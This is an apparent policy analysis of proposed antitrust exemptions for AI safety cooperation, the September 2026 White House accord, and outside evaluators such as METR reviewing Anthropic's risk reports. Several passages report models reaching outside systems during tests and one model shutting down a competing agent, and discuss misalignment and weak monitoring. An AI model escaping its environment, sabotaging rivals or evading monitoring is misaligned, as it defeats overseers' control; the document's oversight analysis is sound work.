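David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the companies should stop asking for permission. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have a "duopoly" at the frontier and can slow down whenever they want. He also wrote that they have commercial reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge product liability claims and customers prefer predictable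 models. This is a strong argument that each company can do more alone, though it is weaker if Google or SpaceXAI is close enough behind to take their customers.

Sacks also advised the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. If they followed this advice literally, they would be making the kind of agreement that creates the antitrust risk. A presidential adviser's encouragement would not protect them if customers sued.

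OpenAI's view that existing law is sufficient is easier to defend for the cooperation it has described than for an agreement to slow development. Altman mentioned shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety, which resemble joint tests more than a limit on compute. Neither he nor Lehane has explained why an agreement to slow development would be legal, and they may not think it would be.

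By November Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the coordination among democracies as a task for governments and industry together. It outlines a law that could, among other things, block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. In June, Felstead had called a statutory duty the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

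### A cartel or a barrier to smaller rivals?

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but do not trust the companies to decide how fast to develop it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. An agreement that preserves every company's current position would benefit the market leader most.

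Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates Amodei's proposals by who bears the burden. Admitting evaluators burdens Anthropic itself, which makes the commitment credible, whereas common limits would also restrain its competitors. The newspaper argues that in any other industry, an agreement among three rivals on how fast to improve their products would be called a cartel. It prefers narrower remedies, such as certified isolation of test environments, rapid incident reporting and full liability for negligent releases. These would directly address escapes like the one in July, but would do less about Amodei's other worry, that AI will improve itself faster than researchers can understand it.

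The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* focuses on smaller companies, which would find new requirements harder to afford. It adds that openly available models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Compliance costs are a real concern. If passing a checkpoint cost $50 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but half for one earning $100 million.

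A limit on compute could instead help smaller companies catch up, if it applied equally to everyone and was high enough to hold back only the leaders. A limit set as a percentage of each company's current computing power would preserve the existing ranking. Critics therefore have good reason to ask who would set the rules and who could vote on them, even if they accept the case for slowing down.

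In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Such talks could reduce the risk of collusion, for example if an independent chair set the agenda, kept a record and excluded discussion of release dates.

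Government supervision would not by itself make an agreement on the pace of AI development legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their programme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. The same limit would apply to the government mediation that Amodei suggested as an alternative to a waiver.

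## Proposals to protect safety cooperation from antitrust law

Only Congress can grant immunity from antitrust law, but federal officials can explain how they intend to apply the law. Companies planning to work with a rival used to consult first the guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and do not appear to have published a replacement.

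### The withdrawn guidelines

The agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected current case law or technology and advised companies to consult statutes and court decisions instead. At the time, Lina Khan chaired the FTC and Jonathan Kanter ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

Frontier developers never fitted easily into the guidelines' safety zones, so they suffered less from losing the guidelines than companies in many other industries. But Just Security argues that even general guidelines reassured companies about how enforcers viewed collaboration, and that their absence has added to uncertainty. A lawyer advising Alder, the invented developer, would now have to rely on old cases from other industries, such as those about engineers' fees and gas heaters.

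The agencies later invited public comments on a replacement. The research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute were among several organisations that asked them to cover AI security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

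### Five kinds of protection

New guidelines are only one of the options. The table ranks five from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | How quickly it could help | Whom it binds | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with officials | Days or weeks | Nobody | Yes, for treble damages |
| Business review letter | Often months | Nobody formally, though the Justice Department normally keeps to it | Yes, for treble damages |
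| Agency guidance | Weeks to years | Nobody formally, though the agencies normally follow it | Yes, for treble damages |
| Notification under the 1984 Act | Up to 30 days after filing | Courts and plaintiffs | Yes, but only for their actual loss |
| Statutory exemption | At once, after Congress passes it | Courts, enforcers and plaintiffs | Yes, but they lose if the companies meet the conditions |

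On 17 September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said he would meet any frontier developer with a concern. No developer had asked for a meeting by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both accounts can be true if the companies approached another agency or waited until after Woodward spoke.

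Officials could tell Alder and its rival Birch their concerns before the companies drafted an agreement, but those officials may not stay in their posts for long. Woodward has led the division only since its acting head left at the end of June, and the Senate has not yet voted on Adam Candeub, the president's nominee for the post, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026).

Companies that want a business review letter must describe their plan to the Justice Department in writing. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The Justice Department may still challenge a plan later, but according to its regulation on these letters, it has never brought a criminal case after full and truthful disclosure. A letter covers only proposed conduct, so OpenAI could not get one for the safety talks it has already held with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

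Just Security considers these reviews too slow for urgent work because they often take months. They are too slow for a newly discovered flaw, but a standing arrangement for sharing information about flaws could get a letter in advance. The agencies can also move faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days.

Guidance has the advantage of covering everyone, including start-ups that can't afford to prepare a detailed request. For Alder and Birch, a letter about their own plan might be more useful than a general statement, so the order of these two remedies is debatable. Woodward has said the administration is considering updating the 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, that statement is a useful model for sharing technical threats and vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for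 agreements on release dates or the pace of development. Guidance doesn't bind courts, but they may find it persuasive in cases brought by states or private plaintiffs, according to the same analysis.

If the federal government decides not to bring an antitrust case, states and private plaintiffs can still sue. In June 2026, the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve state attorneys general sued the following month and obtained a settlement that placed conditions on the merged company, and a group of consumers brought its own case. States and consumers could likewise sue the members of a safety agreement that federal officials had declined to challenge.

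The 1984 Act on joint research limits what private plaintiffs can recover. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection as partial, and the Act would not cover Alder and Birch's promise to delay separately developed models.

Suppose the two companies see a 5% chance that customers will prove $100 million in losses from a joint project. Because damages are trebled, their expected liability is $15 million. A letter or guidance doesn't change that figure unless a judge finds it persuasive. Notification under the 1984 Act, if the project qualifies, cuts the expected liability to $5 million. An exemption that lowered the chance of losing to 0.5% would cut it to $1.5 million, because a plaintiff who won could still claim treble damages. The companies would also have to pay lawyers to establish that the exemption applied.

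### What the Schiff–Banks bill covers

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption for AI on 23 July 2026, together with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. Schiff's office presents it mainly as a defence against distillation. Its summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, goes much further. It covers six risks:

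- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation under their control, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes a loss of control over it, with a probable significant effect on security or public health or safety.
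- AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The list leaves out many harms that people associate with AI safety, such as biased hiring and bad medical advice. It also leaves out distillation by an ordinary commercial rival in Ohio or France, unless the copying creates one of the larger dangers.

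**Sharing.** Under the bill, two or more companies, outside evaluators or state bodies could exchange information about a covered risk in good faith. They could also lend each other software, hardware, data or staff. They would not need a written agreement or have to notify the government. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office is misleading because it refers to notice before "any coordinated action", while the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

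**Coordinated delay.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill does not set a maximum length for a delay. It could therefore protect a limit on training compute as well as a short pause before release, although the sponsors' summary does not list either as something companies could do.

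Under the bill, the companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, although an "insubstantial part" of the action may serve another purpose. A court would have to decide how much is insubstantial. A company that mentioned in passing that a delay would also save money might be protected, but one that chose the length of the delay to suit its sales plans would not be.

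**Internal controls.** A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. Birch might keep Alder's warnings in a system open only to its security staff, and record who reads them. If Birch ignored these requirements, it would lose its protection. Under the wording, Alder appears to keep its protection because it only sent the warnings.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Purpose is usually a question of fact, so plaintiffs might get to read internal emails and question executives before a court ruled on the defence. By contrast, the 2015 Act requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over protected cybersecurity sharing. An exemption that took two years of litigation to establish would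 do little to reassure a small developer.

**Excluded conduct.** The sharing clause does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act also excludes customer lists and future competitive plans. The clause may omit these deliberately, since companies need account details to trace copiers and release dates to plan a delay. The exclusions apply only to sharing, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. That makes some sense, because a joint refusal to release a dangerous model could look like a boycott. But it also means that the main safeguard against abuse of these agreements is the requirement that companies prove their purpose.

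**Secret notices.** The Justice Department would have to withhold the notices from the public and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to argue for one. The FTC and the states would not receive copies.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, the court could stop the arrangement if the Attorney General showed that it would probably increase covered risks overall. For example, a delay might keep a model from the people defending the electricity grid while a foreign rival released an equally dangerous one. The companies would have to stop, but would not owe damages for having tried in good faith.

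Latta's earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave enforcers more power. He offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Companies would have notified the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed their immunity by determining that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves those judgments to a court, which would make the protection more reliable for companies but abuse slower to stop.

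Neither version deals with the other legal obstacles to cooperation, such as customer contracts, European competition law and the use of warnings as evidence in lawsuits.

### Three invented cases

The sponsors had the first case in mind. Alder notices 3,000 accounts sending similar questions from a few networks, and suspects that a Chinese developer is behind them. It sends Birch an attack signature containing the network addresses and the timing and hashes of the prompts. The sharing clause covers this even if Alder is wrong about who was responsible, as long as it acted in good faith to protect against a covered risk. Birch can use the signature to look for the same pattern among its own customers.

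If both companies then agree to block the accounts, the sharing clause no longer protects them, because it does not permit boycotts. They might instead rely on the clause about delays and limits, since blocking an account limits the use of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand. A single notice describing a standing arrangement might be enough, but the bill is unclear on this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have avoided discussing how to counter distillation, so the sponsors should clarify the bill.

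In the second case, tests show that both companies' new models can attack power stations without human help. Alder and Birch want to give CAISI 60 days to examine the models, but neither wants to wait while the other releases its own. Just Security describes a similar situation in which several companies want to offer the government more than the 30 days in the June order. Under the bill, Alder and Birch could begin the delay on the same day they send their notice.

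A customer sues, and Birch's emails show that its model would not have been ready for another 45 days. The agreement therefore delayed Birch's sales by only 15 days, while keeping Alder out of the market for 60. Birch now has to persuade a court that it had no commercial purpose, although this evidence does not prove that it had one. Alder might keep its own protection, because the burden of proof refers to each company's actions. A court could also decide that the agreement as a whole had a second purpose, and that neither company was protected.

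In the third case, Alder and Birch exchange launch dates and subscription prices at a meeting about biological risks. The prices are easy to deal with because the bill excludes them and nobody needs a rival's prices to make a model safer. The two companies could face an ordinary antitrust case for sharing them.

The launch dates are harder to judge. The companies can hardly plan a joint delay without discussing when each model would otherwise come out. But if they are comparing virology tests, the dates serve no obvious safety purpose and the exemption probably would not cover them. The companies could avoid the problem by giving the dates to an outside lawyer, who would tell both sides only whether their schedules overlapped.

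### Felstead's alternatives

Felstead's suggestion to add an express provision for frontier developers to the 2015 Act is narrower than the Schiff–Banks bill. It would give AI companies rules that lawyers have used for ten years. Depending on the drafting, they could also get the Act's protections for trade secrets and legal privilege, which the new bill lacks. But the 2015 Act covers sharing and help against attacks, so an amendment limited to shared research would not protect a joint delay. The protection would also expire with the Act unless Congress renewed it.

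Felstead would prefer to bring about a pause through a statutory duty that binds every developer. The Schiff–Banks bill would require less of Congress, but any developer could stay out of the agreement and sell while the others wait.

### What enforcers and antitrust experts say

Four current and former enforcers commented on the companies' request within a week of Amodei's essay, and none supported an exemption. Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies were asking for barriers against competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits to development.

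Woodward was more welcoming but thought existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety. Khan wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exemption for AI. Kanter said companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

These statements are reassuring about shared tests and warnings, but less so about a joint delay, because saying that "legitimate" collaboration is legal does not settle whether an agreed delay is legitimate. None of the four could speak for private plaintiffs, who filed *Buist v. Anthropic* the day after Woodward's remarks. Khan and Kanter were also in charge when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, which had helped companies distinguish legitimate collaboration from illegitimate collaboration.

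In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. The Chamber chose the experts and published a selection of their comments without names, so the results don't show what antitrust lawyers in general think. They are also a poor guide to what the experts would think of an exemption limited to sharing information about threats, because the question was about slowing or coordinating releases.

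One expert commented that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies could excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. A third thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. The expert most open to an exemption wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

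### Would an exemption entrench the leaders?

PYMNTS, summarising a report in The Hill, says that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao share this suspicion and call the request a ruse.

The worry is weaker for a simple delay. If Alder and Birch hold back their models for 60 days, a smaller rival with a comparable model has 60 days to win their customers. The bill also protects companies of any size, and according to Just Security it should help start-ups, which now struggle most with the cost of legal advice. Ferguson objects to an exemption combined with regulation, but the bill imposes no safety rules.

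But the bill lets companies "limit" a release as well as delay it. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to give a powerful hacking model only to ten trusted partners, all large software companies. Smaller software companies would have to compete against rivals with better tools, much as Singh fears with Project Glasswing. The ban on boycotts would not apply, because it covers only the sharing clause. The excluded companies could still argue that the choice of partners had a commercial purpose, though they would need to find out how Alder and Birch chose.

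According to an article in Just Security, the safeguards make abuse of the exemption highly unlikely. The writers advised the bill's sponsors, so their confidence is unsurprising, but they are right that the burden of proof should discourage an obvious cartel. It may be less effective against a group that sincerely wants to reduce a danger but chooses a restriction that also suits its members. Congress could address this by requiring companies to choose partners by published criteria and to share safety information with any developer able to keep it secure.

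### Secret notices

Companies have a good reason to want the notices kept secret. A company might write in a notice that a particular model can disable a hospital network, and attackers who read it would learn which model to steal. If every notice became public, companies would describe the risk as vaguely as they could.

However, the bill would keep much more than the dangerous details secret. The companies and the Justice Department would not have to tell anyone else that an agreement existed, who had joined it or when it ended. A customer waiting for a late product could not tell whether companies had agreed to delay it. The FTC could not check whether the Justice Department had overlooked a problem, and officials under political pressure could ignore a notice without anyone finding out.

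The 1984 Act has a better solution, which is to publish the partners' names and a short description but keep the rest of the filing confidential. For AI, the department could publish only the participants' names, the length of the delay and which of the six categories the risk falls into. Even this might reveal that a company had a dangerous unreleased model, so the department could wait to publish until the delay was over. The late notice would help customers less if they wanted an injunction, but it would still let them seek damages.

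### Rules that may become obsolete

One member of the Chamber's panel feared that technology would soon overtake rules written by Congress, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. This is a serious concern because AI changes quickly. For example, a law written in 2023 would probably not have mentioned agents that break out of their test environment.

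The bill defines most of the risks by their consequences, which partly protects it from becoming outdated. A biological weapon remains a covered risk whether a chatbot or some future kind of system helps to make it. The references to distillation and model weights may become outdated sooner, but they are examples within a broader definition of unauthorised access. The larger danger is that courts will interpret "insubstantial" or "reasonable internal controls" in unexpected ways, and that Congress will be slow to correct them.

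Companies can't rely on guidance that officials can easily withdraw. The 2000 guidelines lasted 24 years, but companies have now been without a replacement for almost two years. An automatic expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the exemption, but the exemption could lapse, as the 2015 Act repeatedly has. A compulsory review every three years would be safer, with the exemption staying in force in the meantime.

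Congress could also separate the bill's protection for shared warnings from its clause on delays. The case for protecting shared warnings is much stronger, because that protection follows a model that has worked reasonably well since 2015 and leaves every company free to release what it likes. The clause on delays is newer and riskier, and should have a time limit and some public notice. The agencies could issue useful guidance on sharing without waiting for Congress.

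### Where the bill stands

The exemption is not law as of 5 December 2026, and reports differ on how close it came to being included in the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, under the headline *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. "Sought" describes the legal position more accurately, because although senators may have agreed among themselves to include the exemption, the Senate has still not passed its defence bill.

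Latta offered his version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. The House passed the bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but there is no clear public record that it voted on Latta's amendment. He and the other sponsors introduced their separate bill the next day, which suggests that they still needed another way to get the proposal through Congress.

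Negotiators from both chambers could still add the exemption to the final defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use that bill to tighten controls on chip exports, which the House Speaker and Democratic leader both support. There appears to be no comparable public commitment to the antitrust exemption. Enforcers' scepticism need not block the exemption, since the Senate voted 77 to 22 in late September for an antitrust exemption for college sports.

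If Congress does not pass the Schiff–Banks bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Schiff and Whitesides would then be in the majority in their chambers. Whitesides also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party House group that plans to write and promote AI bills.

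## The White House accord of September 2026 and outside auditors

While Congress considered an antitrust exemption, the White House reached an agreement that needed no legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is one page of promises about how each company will check its own models. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

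### The four layers

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as the developer intends) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not break into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
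- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who also assesses whether the controls work;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and receive everyone's reports.

At Alder, the invented developer, the first layer might be software that monitors AI agents for attempts to reach the internet. The internal team could stage attempts to test whether the software detects them. The auditor could repeat the test without warning the team, and the board committee would receive both sets of results.

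Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. For example, if Alder designed its software to review only one agent session in twenty, Alder passes the audit as long as the auditor confirms that the software does this.

### What the accord leaves open

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets up no certification process. Business Standard adds that there is no common auditor or single test method. A company does not have to publish its auditor's findings. The accord gives neither the auditor nor the government power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require a model to be held back until then.

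The accord does not define "independent" either. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors on the committee would owe their seats to the executive whose decisions they review.

### The deadlines announced on 3 December

The accord contained no dates. The White House set up a task force to oversee AI policy, and it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the dates below, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

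| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How detailed the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
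| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the directors don't meet |

The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), calls these "minimum internal standards", so each company apparently writes its own. But the six have also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and good practice. The government helped set the dates but has announced no role in approving the standards.

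The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the audit. The auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own work. US rules forbid auditors of public companies from doing this.

The new dates make the promises easier to check. A deception case would be stronger against a company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor than against one that, like the 2023 signatories, had promised to "work toward" sharing information.

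### What a contract with an evaluator has to settle

The accord does not specify the terms of an audit, so how useful an audit is depends largely on the contract between the company and its evaluator. The best public example is Anthropic's arrangement with the non-profit METR, announced on 15 October.

**Access.** Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this level of access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing a risk report's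 chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

A contract should also specify who secures the test environment. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

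Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude, so it has more to lose from a bad relationship with Anthropic.

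Companies still choose their own auditors. One remedy comes from financial auditing, where US law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a public company's auditor. The board committee described in the accord could do the same, but the accord only requires it to oversee the work and receive reports. Appointing auditors for a fixed term that the company cannot cut short after a critical report would also help.

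An evaluator with several clients learns confidential information about competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an evaluator told one developer that a rival was holding back a model, and the developer slowed down in response, customers might accuse the evaluator of passing messages between members of a cartel. The evaluator's contract should therefore forbid it to pass on release dates or unreleased results. Using a separate team for each client would make this rule easier to follow.

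Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still redact information. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

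Suppose METR found that a model was about to cause serious harm and Anthropic's managers disagreed. Publishing might take weeks, and the decisive evidence might be confidential. Press accounts of the agreement do not mention any right to take such evidence directly to a government agency. California's whistleblower protection covers only certain employees of a developer, so an outside evaluator may have to rely on the contract. A good clause would name the agencies the evaluator may warn and let it show them unredacted evidence when it reasonably believes that people are in danger.

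### Visiting auditors, resident evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company all the time, much as supervisors do at large banks, instead of reviewing documents and test results at set intervals, as in a periodic audit. Anthropic made the same comparison with bank supervisors when it announced the METR arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The evaluators' daily work resembles that of bank supervisors more closely than their legal position does.

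| | Periodic auditor | Resident evaluator | US bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right of access** | Contract | Contract | Statute |
| **Who chooses them** | The company | The company | The government |
| **What they see** | Mostly what the company supplies | Many internal systems, and staff who can answer questions | All the bank's affairs; examiners can question staff under oath |
| **What they publish** | Whatever the contract allows | At Anthropic, their conclusions, subject to redactions | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
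| **If the company ignores them** | They can tell the board or resign | They can also criticise the company in public | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives |

Bank examiners work largely in secret and rely on their agencies' legal powers. Resident evaluators rely mainly on publicity, so restrictions on what they can publish matter more than similar restrictions on examiners. Even legal powers do not guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

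Involving an outsider can improve a company's own checks, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July, the company announced three incidents it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident that was seven months old. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

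At that scale, six people can check little for themselves. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners. If each evaluator read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, the six would need almost 670 years to read 481 million. They have to use software to decide what to read, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of its scan. An evaluator that used Claude for this would be relying on the kind of system it was examining.

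### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published on 20 October shows what a more limited audit can achieve. It covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August about the Mythos 5 model and an unreleased model used internally. The section deals with misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of behaviour in controlled tests, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

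Anthropic's case for "low" is that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It also argues that if a model did misbehave in some situations, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. METR took on the review before Anthropic introduced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but they did not affect the review's conclusions.

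METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's view is only modestly reassuring, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

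The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such a difference can matter a great deal. To use invented figures, if the public evidence implied that monitoring caught 90% of dangerous actions and the full evidence implied 70%, three times as many would get through as the public evidence implied. Readers of the review learn that they should trust the monitoring less, but they cannot judge how much less without seeing the examples.

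In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

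METR had much better access for its next review of this risk, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also wrote a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in it that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

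METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. In October, METR saw relatively little and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR saw far more, but readers could check less of its reasoning. One solution would be to let a second evaluator or a government agency see the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR.

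### A first step or a substitute for law?

Supporters can point out that the companies signed the accord just 17 days after Amodei's essay, and that the signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, and SpaceXAI, which is not in the Frontier Model Forum. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the kind of internal work that led to the Hugging Face attack. The National Law Review article adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls is familiar from finance and other industries. METR's work supports that principle, since even a fairly light review found weaknesses that the public could not have seen.

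The opposing argument is that the accord gives politicians a reason not to legislate. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, the president's adviser, presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves.

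Companies may also drop promises made to one president when the next takes office. After the 2024 election, only some of the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments told reporters they would keep them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

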